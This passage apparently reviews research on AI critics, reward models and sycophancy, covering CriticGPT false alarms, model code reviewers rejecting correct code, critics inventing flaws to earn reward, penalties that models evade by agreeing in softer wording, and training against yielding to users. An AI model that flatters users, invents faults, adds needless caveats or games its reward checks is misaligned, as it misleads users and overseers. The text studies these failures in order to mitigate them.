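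One critique from CriticGPT reported both a serious fault and a trivial one. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. The critique correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also listed as a fault that the code opened files only for reading, although the task required nothing else.

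### Why thoroughness alone rewards fault-finding

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. If each comment has a 20% chance of catching the bug, independently of the others, five comments catch it 67% of the time and ten catch it 89% of the time, but on average eight of those ten are wrong or beside the point. A critic that gets positive feedback only for catching the bug is therefore rewarded for adding comments. CriticGPT's training worked against this because OpenAI told contractors to favour accurate, concise critiques without trivial complaints when they scored overall quality.

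The trained critic was, if anything, too cautious. On naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, so the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic quote passages and comment on them, generates 28 samples for each answer and keeps the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

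Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward model score of 1.0 and one with six comments has a score of 0.4. If each comment adds $\lambda = 0.1$ to the score, the short critique ranks higher, with 1.2 against 1.0. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the long one ranks higher, with 1.6 against 1.4. Raising $\lambda$ therefore produces critiques with more real bugs but also more false ones, without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT averages four comments per critique.

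McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because collecting labels and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive.

### False alarms when most answers are sound

How much to trust a critic's flags also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty answers and 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, it flags 90 faulty answers and 270 sound ones, so only 25% of its flags are right.

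The same critic would look much better on data like CriticGPT's training set, where most of the code contained an inserted bug. If 95% of answers were faulty, 98% of its flags would be right. A critic trained on such data also gets little practice at recognizing answers without faults.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's reports were therefore informative, but about three-quarters of them did not lead to a much lower rating. The 24% may also include some mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that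 invented problems sometimes mislead raters.

### When flags become negative feedback

Suppose a developer trains a model on the flags from the worked example, scoring flagged answers 0 and the rest 1. Three-quarters of the penalised answers are sound, but sound answers still score 0.70 on average and faulty ones 0.10, against an overall mean of 0.64. Their average advantages are +0.06 and −0.54, so if the false alarms are random, training still pushes the model towards sound answers.

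As with faulty checkers, false alarms that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. Suppose half the sound answers are plain and half include needless warnings, and the critic flags 50% of the plain ones but only 10% of the others. It still flags 30% of sound answers overall, but the plain ones now have an average advantage of −0.14 and the ones with warnings +0.26. If the critic flagged every reply to the finance blogger that left out tax and inflation, the model would learn to add needless caveats to a correct sum. Using only penalties would not help, because plain answers would still receive more of them.

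In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT. They accept over-sensitive checks during training, where catching mistakes matters most, but warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious.

### How strict model reviewers are

General-purpose models also reject a lot of good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on programming tasks with one correct and one faulty solution each, asking whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, others also asked for a reason, and the longest asked for a corrected version if the verdict was no. The table gives percentages for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

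| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict, reason and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | Verdict, reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

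Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct code than asking for a verdict alone. If one program in ten were faulty, 29% of GPT-4o's rejections would be right with the shortest prompt and 13% with the longest. The exact rates are unstable. In a second set of results with the longest prompt, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct programs, compared with 36.0% in the first. Some rejections may be defensible, because a requirement in ordinary language can have more than one reasonable reading.

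Most of the mistaken objections described faults that did not exist. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, critics claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example of it failing. In 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Trivial complaints about style or speed were rare.

Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running both the original code and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's own tests, and overturning the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct HumanEval programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models accepted slightly more faulty code. However, anyone who has good tests can check the code without a critic.

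In essay marking, models lean less consistently towards strictness or leniency. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 model judges on 2,377 essays and found that the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Switching between versions of the same model changed strictness by up to 133 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which models marked essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people discounted. But *MAGIC* (2025) found some grade inflation, with the model's marks clustering near the average.

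Strictness can also vary within one task. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) had a model and human evaluators score statistical reports. The model's scores were only 0.05 lower than the evaluators' overall, but it gave 0.75 for how well the reports explained the limits of their data, while the evaluators gave 0.94. Model judges are not always harsh. In *BenGER* (2026), a judge of German legal answers averaged within 0.01 points of human reviewers.

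If a judge is equally harsh on every response, the harshness cancels out in GRPO, but it matters if the developer uses a fixed pass mark or compares scores from two versions of the judge.

Sharma and colleagues found that a model's criticism of an argument can also follow the user's stated opinion. Neither McAleese and colleagues nor Jin and Chen varied the author's stated opinion of the code, so their results don't show whether code critics do the same.

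### Rewarding critics for being right and useful

A critic can give the right mark while reporting faults that don't exist. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for how close its marks were to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0, the model could earn the full reward by giving 0 and describing a flaw that wasn't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the mark, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks, although the second model also judged that quality.

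Models that wrote proofs had the opposite fault. They tended to declare their own work correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in it. Shao and colleagues made 76% of the reward depend on the proof and 24% on the model's assessment of it. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect and up to 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model assesses it accurately and 0.76 if the model scores it 0.

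Another approach is to reward a critic when its comments lead to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for code by running the revised programs. But *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such rewards can produce critics that are too timid or too aggressive, depending on how the outcomes are counted.

One reward used to train a critic gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right and 0 if the final answer was wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that asking for a revision would fix a wrong answer half the time and make a right one wrong half the time. Leaving the answer alone earns $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$ on average. Asking for a revision earns $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.20$, so the critic learns to object to an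 answer that is probably right. In the experiments, this reward led to more corrections but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers made wrong.

If the reward is 1 for a right final answer, the critic's expected reward is 0.75 for leaving the answer alone and 0.50 for urging a revision. Critics trained this way seldom made right answers wrong, but they got only a little better at fixing wrong ones. Subtracting the original answer's score from the reward made little difference, as expected, because that score is already fixed when the critic starts writing.

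Xi and colleagues' solution was to reward correct verdicts first, then add a reward for better final answers while keeping the first reward. They report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks for one 7-billion-parameter model. *RefCritic* (2025) also found it useful to train on verdicts first. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained critics of generated websites and found that introducing the two rewards in stages worked better than using either alone or mixing them from the start. *ReCrit* (2026) instead bases the reward on how an answer's correctness changes between the first attempt and the revision. All these methods need a way to check the result, which is harder to find for a poem than for a program.

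### When false alarms are worth the cost

A harsh critic can be worthwhile if a missed fault would be expensive. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as

$$P(\text{right}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If checking a flag takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, the critic whose flags are right 25% of the time saves time on average only when a missed bug would take up more than 70 minutes. The average flag loses 2.5 minutes if the missed bug would take up an hour, and saves nearly 25 hours if it is a security hole that would take up 100 hours.

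This calculation assumes that somebody checks every flag. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy reviewer, though they base this on practical experience and don't measure it. If engineers read only half the flags from a critic that catches 90% of bugs, they learn of 45% of the bugs. If they read 90% of the flags from a quieter critic that catches 60% of bugs, they learn of 54%. OpenAI therefore accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it lets developers adjust the balance through written instructions.

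Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that people were reading the comments, but it doesn't show how many were correct, because an author may follow a trivial suggestion or ignore a correct one.

Models can also screen alarms from conventional bug-finding software. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method correctly classified 93–94% of a company's alarms. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was below the 90% that companies expect, so people still had to do some of the checking. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a team may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

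## Removing the reward for agreement

When researchers retrained reward models on counterfactual examples, the models' preferences on flattery moved no closer to people's. Developers can also correct the reward itself without changing the labels, either by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake or by replacing the single learned score with a weighted list of written criteria.

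### The smallest sufficient penalty

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out how large a penalty must be to stop training from making a model more sycophantic. On a prompt that contains a mistake, the corrected score is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base policy's rate is

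$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. If training would not raise agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

Suppose again that agreeing answers score 1.0, correcting answers score 0.5 and the base policy agrees with the mistake 30% of the time. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5\beta}$, so the smallest penalty is 0.5 at every pressure. With that penalty, both kinds of answer score 0.5 and agreement stays at 30%. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the score of agreeing answers to −0.5. At pressure 1, their total weight is $0.3 \times 0.607 = 0.182$ and that of correcting answers is $0.7 \times 1.649 = 1.154$, so agreement falls to 14%.

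If scores vary within each group, the penalty needed depends on the pressure. In the earlier example with a few superb corrections, the smallest penalty needed is 0.21 at pressure 1 and zero at pressure 4, where training already reduces agreement without one.

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking among agreeing answers or among the rest. Training still favours a clear correction over a clumsy one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF produces.

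They also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a mistake, because a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not suit new prompts. The single penalty holds only the average rate of agreement steady. In the earlier example, 35% of prompts have a reward gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of −0.2. A penalty of about 0.12 at pressure 4 keeps the average at the original 30%, but the model then agrees with 66% of mistakes in the first group and 11% in the second.

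Shapira and colleagues did not test the derivation by training a model with the penalty. They also leave open whether such a penalty would preserve the other benefits of preference training better than cruder methods do.

### What detector errors cost

To apply the penalty, developers need a detector for answers that endorse the user's mistake. Agreement is often implicit, as when a model suggests a livelier title but doesn't correct the blogger's wrong figure. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect any practical detector to make errors, which the model may learn to exploit during training.

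The table shows how often a model agrees with the user after training with a penalty of 1.5. In every row, agreeing answers score 1.0 before the penalty and other answers score 0.5.

| Case | Before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is wrong, detector is accurate | 30% | 14% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| User is wrong, detector misses one agreeing answer in ten | 30% | 18% | 24% | 86% |
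| User is right, detector penalises agreement anyway | 90% | 77% | 14% | under 0.1% |

If the detector misses answers that agree in softer wording, those answers keep their score of 1.0 and still score higher than the corrections. Under strong pressure, the model switches from agreeing openly to agreeing in the softer wording.

If the detector penalises agreement with users who are right, the model learns to contradict them. Even the smaller penalty of 0.5 would hold agreement with these users at 90%, whereas ordinary training at pressure 4 would raise it to 98.5%.

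### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. The probe computed a sycophancy score from the reward model's internal activity as the model processed an answer, and they subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward.

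Papadatos and Freedman trained and tested the probe on about 400 labelled examples. One set consisted of opinion questions, where any answer that agreed with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would penalise all agreement, even with a user who says that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative. Agreement on these counted as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The remaining examples were open questions and comments on poems.

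The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a set of political questions outside its training data.

For the main test, the researchers applied the penalty to UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters trained on human and AI-generated preferences. A chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest score. The user said they liked the poem in some prompts, said they disliked it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments written after a stated opinion were more positive than those written without one.

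A model that ignored the user's opinion would give the same result for liked and disliked poems. Starling-LM, another chatbot the researchers tested, gave feedback that was more positive than its neutral comment 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. This 63-percentage-point difference measures its sycophancy.

As the researchers chose from more drafts, this difference grew with UltraRM's ordinary scores and shrank with the penalty. They had set the penalty to vary only three-quarters as much as the original score between drafts of the same comment, so it did not dominate the choice.

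The experiment measured only sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the comments remained useful. Choosing among 32 drafts also gives a model less opportunity to exploit the probe's errors than a long run of reinforcement learning would. The labels for the poem examples treated praise as sycophantic whenever the user liked the poem, however good it was, so a probe trained on them may penalise praise that the poem deserves.

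Fein and colleagues later tried a related method on newer reward models. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias and erased it, so it could no longer affect the score. This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but they class sycophancy among the biases that are harder to correct this way. One likely reason is that agreeing with the user is sometimes right, so erasing all trace of agreement would also remove information that the reward model needs.

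### Penalties that move the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes how training against one bias can strengthen another that tends to occur with it. In its main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy on those questions.

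Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another bias or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out both failures.

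A penalty on agreement could fail in the same way. A model that was no longer rewarded for endorsing the blogger's sum might correct it but flatter the blogger as a gifted writer, which a detector of agreement would miss. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the new model's answers, and repeating the test from at least two starting models.

### A reward made of written criteria

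A reward model's single score doesn't show which qualities produced it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) build a reward from separate criteria, so that developers can see and change what each one contributes. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader.

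Each criterion covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are therefore separate criteria, which lets a developer penalise both. The experiments used 89 of the criteria, mainly those on which the test responses differed enough to be informative. If $\phi_i$ is a response's score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

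$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

This resembles the regression that Sharma and colleagues used to explain raters' choices, except that developers train on the result.

Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of responses on the criteria. It was also given the whole constitution and ranked the responses by picking the one that best followed it, then the best of those left, and so on. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted about 800 such rankings, assuming that each response's chance of being picked next is proportional to $e^{r}$. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

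A grader can't reliably recognise sycophancy from one response, because praise for a poem may be sincere. The researchers therefore had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt and obtain a fresh response to the neutral version. The grader then compared the judgements in the two responses, ignoring tone and length, and scored from 0 to 4 how far the original judgement had moved from the neutral one. If the model approves a blogger's paragraph when the blogger sounds proud but corrects it when the prompt is neutral, the change in verdict scores at least 3.

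A shift toward what the user wants to hear counts as sycophancy, while a shift away from it counts under a separate criterion, performative independence. A model may answer the same question differently twice, so the method averages over many comparisons.

### Why the weight came out positive

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the fitted reward should give sycophancy a negative weight. The weight was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma. Gemma's fitted reward was therefore higher when a response deferred to the user's opinion.

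This can happen because the weights reflect the rankings a model produced, even if they conflict with the constitution. Gemma had the constitution's text when it ranked the responses, but tended to rank sycophantic ones higher. The problem may have been hard to notice because the ranking task included the user's opinion and several responses, but not what Gemma would have written without that opinion. A warm review of a poem the user loves can look kind and appropriate until someone compares it with the neutral review.

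The exact weight is less certain than its sign, because many of the 89 criteria overlap. Some of the apparent preference for sycophancy could be a preference for a related quality, such as warmth, that the other criteria measured imperfectly.

Here this preference is a single number that the researchers could change, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden among billions of parameters. They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The rankings still determined how much each criterion mattered. This constraint prevents the model from directly rewarding sycophancy, but it allows a weight of zero, so reducing sycophancy may still require an explicit penalty.

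### Penalising changes of judgement

Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for shifts in either direction. A penalty only on sycophancy would leave the model free to contradict everyone. Suppose a poem deserves three out of five and the user loves it. The sycophancy penalty would apply to a rating of five, which shifts toward the user's opinion, but not to a rating of one, which is just as wrong.

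For each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, the researchers had five responses, written to justify ratings from one to five. They selected the response with the highest corrected reward and trained the model to imitate it. They repeated this with several penalty strengths, then asked each trained model to rate new texts that the user claimed to like or dislike.

Increasing the penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, which the researchers had left out of this training. With the stronger penalties, it was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison. It did not disappear, partly because grading errors sometimes made a more sycophantic response look less sycophantic.

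A smaller difference doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate, since a model that gave every text three out of five would show no difference. To check overall quality, the researchers used 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions. Scores did not consistently fall as the penalty increased, but some trained models scored below their original versions. With 200 questions, a score near 80% is uncertain by five or six points either way, so moderate losses could go unnoticed. Neither test measures the quality of feedback on someone's writing.

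Other experiments support the claim that the weights can be adjusted separately. Changing the weights on political arguments shifted a model's political lean with little effect on how harmful its answers were. But all these experiments selected from fixed sets of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model would write new responses throughout training and have more chances to exploit the graders' errors or gaps in the criteria.

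### Biases that the criteria cannot express

Written criteria can also block a bias if no combination of them expresses it well. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations, using labels they had altered to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as the share of altered labels rose, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Models trained with the written criteria changed little, with or without the restrictions on the signs of the weights.

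One criterion measured whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so a weight on it could penalise unequal treatment but not specifically reward stereotyped answers. The sycophancy criterion measures shifts toward the user, so biased rankings can give it a positive weight, as Gemma's rankings did.

The comparison somewhat favours the written criteria. The researchers fitted them to 200 pairs from the biased hiring task and unaltered rankings from three other tasks, but adapted the ordinary reward models using 400 hiring pairs, with no unaltered data to balance them.

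### Whether feedback from models escapes rater bias

If human raters are the source of the bias, an obvious remedy is to have a model judge the answers by written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, and an early result from Papadatos and Freedman also suggests it could work. They tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, and found that selecting more strongly for its scores made comments on poems less sycophantic, even without a penalty for sycophancy. They suggest that the lack of direct human bias may explain this, but they also note that the model that produced the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, and that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn to be sycophantic.

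More recent evidence is less favourable. The general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 favoured agreeable answers more than people did, but had no constitution to follow. In 2026, Gemma ranked answers using a constitution, and its rankings still rewarded sycophancy. Developers usually train such models on human preferences, so a model acting as judge may pass on a bias learned from earlier raters.

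The results for Qwen and GPT-OSS show that not every model judge favours sycophancy, so developers have to test the one they plan to use. Each of the three models mostly ranked responses it had written itself, which may explain some of the difference between their weights. Having all three rank the same set would separate the judges' biases from differences in the responses.

Developers could also remove the user's opinion from the prompt before a model ranks the responses. Gaebler and colleagues removed it when scoring sycophancy but not when ranking responses, so they did not test whether removing it from the rankings would have changed Gemma's preference. This method would suit questions of fact and reviews of a text better than requests for advice, where a good answer often depends on what the user wants.

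## Training models to resist pushback, and what they can lose

A model that is not rewarded for agreeing with users can still give in when a user objects to its answer. Developers can train it to keep its answer, but users who object are sometimes right, and a model that resists every objection will not correct its mistakes.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

An early method fine-tunes a model on examples with invented users whose opinions are unrelated to the truth. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, made true and false claims from 17 public collections of labelled text. For example, if a collection labelled "this movie is great" as positive, the true claim would be that it is positive and the false claim that it is not. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and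 trained the model to answer based only on whether the claim was true.

The researchers left out of the training data any claims that the model misjudged when the prompt included no opinion. A model that can't tell whether a claim is true sees no pattern in the right answers, so it may learn to agree or disagree at random. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM behaved erratically after training without this filter. With the filter, it was close to perfect on a test of false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446.

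Before the training, the larger Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all these false sums when asked neutrally, but accepted them when a professor of mathematics did. Afterwards, they rejected nearly all of them in both cases. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it could not tell which of the training claims were true.

Every sum in the test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have got a perfect score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test true sums, which their models could not reliably recognise even without a professor's opinion. The training data did include users who were right, but none who gave evidence or told the model something it didn't know, so it could teach the model to ignore opinions but not to learn from people.

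Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, checked for overcorrection in three open models fine-tuned on data of this kind. For 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". The fine-tuned models accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. The comparison lacks a plain untrained baseline, but the same models accepted 61–75% when they were prompted to think step by step instead of being fine-tuned.

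Those prompted models were also sycophantic, answering correctly less than 10% of the time when the user suggested an error. Beigi and colleagues' method rewards each step of reasoning that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Models trained with it accepted 65–80% of valid corrections and answered correctly 43–50% of the time when the user suggested an error. However, a model isn't clearly wrong to reject a hesitant suggestion that comes without a reason, so a better test would give the model evidence.

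### Yielding and updating

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, built such a test. A model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user replies, "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?" If it is wrong, it gets a reference note that supports the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. Two rates summarise what happens:

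- **Unsupported yielding** is the share of right answers that the model abandons under pressure.
- **Rational updating** is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after seeing the evidence.

In another version, the words "I think" come before the same evidence, so it appears to be the user's own claim. The questions cover common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false fact checking and algebra. The table gives each model's average rates, in percent, before any extra training.

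| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Presenting the evidence as the user's claim lowered updating by 7 to 15 points. Some caution may be reasonable when the model cannot check a fact, but it can check a worked solution equally well no matter who supplies it. Gemma's updating on algebra still fell from 75.9% to 51.9%.

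A model can have a high updating rate without weighing evidence well. On true-or-false questions, a model that switched its answer after any message would score 100% on both yielding and updating. Llama-3.1-8B came fairly close on fact checking, with 91.2% yielding and 79.9% updating. All the evidence in the test was also sound, so a model would not be penalized for believing all of it.

### What the training changed

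Ma and colleagues made two kinds of preference pair for each model. In resistance pairs, the preferred response kept a right answer under pressure, and in updating pairs, it corrected a wrong answer when given evidence. They used DPO, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected responses, to train separate versions on resistance pairs, updating pairs and both.

The number of pairs closely matches the number of questions on which each untrained model had already behaved well. Llama-3.1-8B had 336 resistance pairs and 875 updating pairs, whereas Qwen, which seldom yielded, had 1,006 and 786. Each model's pairs therefore seem to come from its own successes. The combined sets added the two kinds together without balancing their numbers.

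The clearest trade-off appeared when Llama-3.1-8B checked facts. The table shows changes in percentage points on questions held out of training.

| Pairs used | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Updating | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

If these questions started from the baseline rates, resistance training cut how often the model gave in to unsupported objections from about 91% to 58%, and how often it updated on sound evidence in a note from about 80% to 26%. Its accuracy on the first answer also fell by 7.1 points.

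Resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases across the four models and question sets, but updating got worse on at least one measure in nine of those 12. In some cases, training on updating alone also increased yielding. On algebra, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's updating in response to a reference note by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

Training on both goals removed only part of the trade-off. In seven of the 16 cases, at least one measure improved while another got worse. These counts include changes of any size, some of them tiny. The misconception test had only 120 held-out questions, so a change of 1.4 points in updating can come from a single answer. But the fact-checking result is substantial, since combined training kept most of the reduction in yielding without the loss of updating.

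Resistance training backfired on Qwen3-8B, raising yielding on all four question sets by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The model already behaved as the training pairs rewarded, so it had little to gain from them. The training method also mattered. When Ma and colleagues had Qwen imitate the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, yielding fell on three of the four sets, though on one by only 0.3 points. Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the preferred answer less likely, might explain the difference, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

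### Whether yielding and updating share components

To look for a reason for the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each part of a network shifted the network's preference between the right and wrong answers. They ranked the parts once for pressure and once for evidence. On the misconception questions, the two lists of the 50 most influential neurons shared 32 to 45, depending on the model, while two random lists would share almost none.

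They also averaged how each kind of message shifted the network's internal activity, which gave one direction for pressure and another for evidence. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and question sets. Pushing activity against the pressure direction will therefore tend to reduce updating on evidence too.

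This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both directions start from the same point, the model's state before any second message, so both include the effect of receiving a message at all. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a cosine of 0.785 in a similar analysis but withdrew it as evidence because shuffled labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a stronger test. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they zeroed 1,000 weights that supported giving way to users. They chose these weights without using any examples of models updating on information from other sources. Afterwards, the models gave way to users less and largely kept their general abilities, but they were also less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

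When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70–85% overlap, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights. They found no consistent evidence that excessive praise or moral validation depends on the same weights.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the behaviours by removing from each direction the part that points along the other:

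$$v_{\text{yield}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{yield}} - \frac{v_{\text{yield}}\cdot v_{\text{update}}}{\lVert v_{\text{update}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{update}}$$

At a cosine of 0.6, this separation leaves a direction 80% as long as the original. The researchers then added the separated directions to the network's activity as it answered the misconception questions. They counted a setting as selective if both updating rates rose and yielding did not. The separation increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the two updating rates rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. In the best setting for Qwen, yielding did not change and each updating rate rose by 1.3 points, or about one question.

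### The trade-off without training

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar pattern in much larger models. They had either the user or a reliable source endorse an answer that contradicted the model's own, and half of these answers were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the users' answers, but also only 27% of the reliable sources' answers. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus may simply hold its answers more firmly. Within a single model, however, instructions that mentioned only resisting the user also lowered the influence of reliable sources.

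Instructions can have other drawbacks. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that they often reduced agreement with users' errors but sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain ones. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic could backfire. When asked to consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, the model showed almost no sycophancy and still responded to genuine evidence. So the trade-off may depend on how developers try to reduce yielding.

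It may also depend on how much a model can write before it commits to an answer. Lee replied to open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no evidence or alternative. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%. If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $k$ the share of those it abandons and $c$ the share of wrong ones it corrects, accuracy changes by

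$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

The longer replies raised accuracy by 5.7 points with $a$ at 66%. A model that started above 76% would have lost accuracy if $c$ and $k$ were the same.

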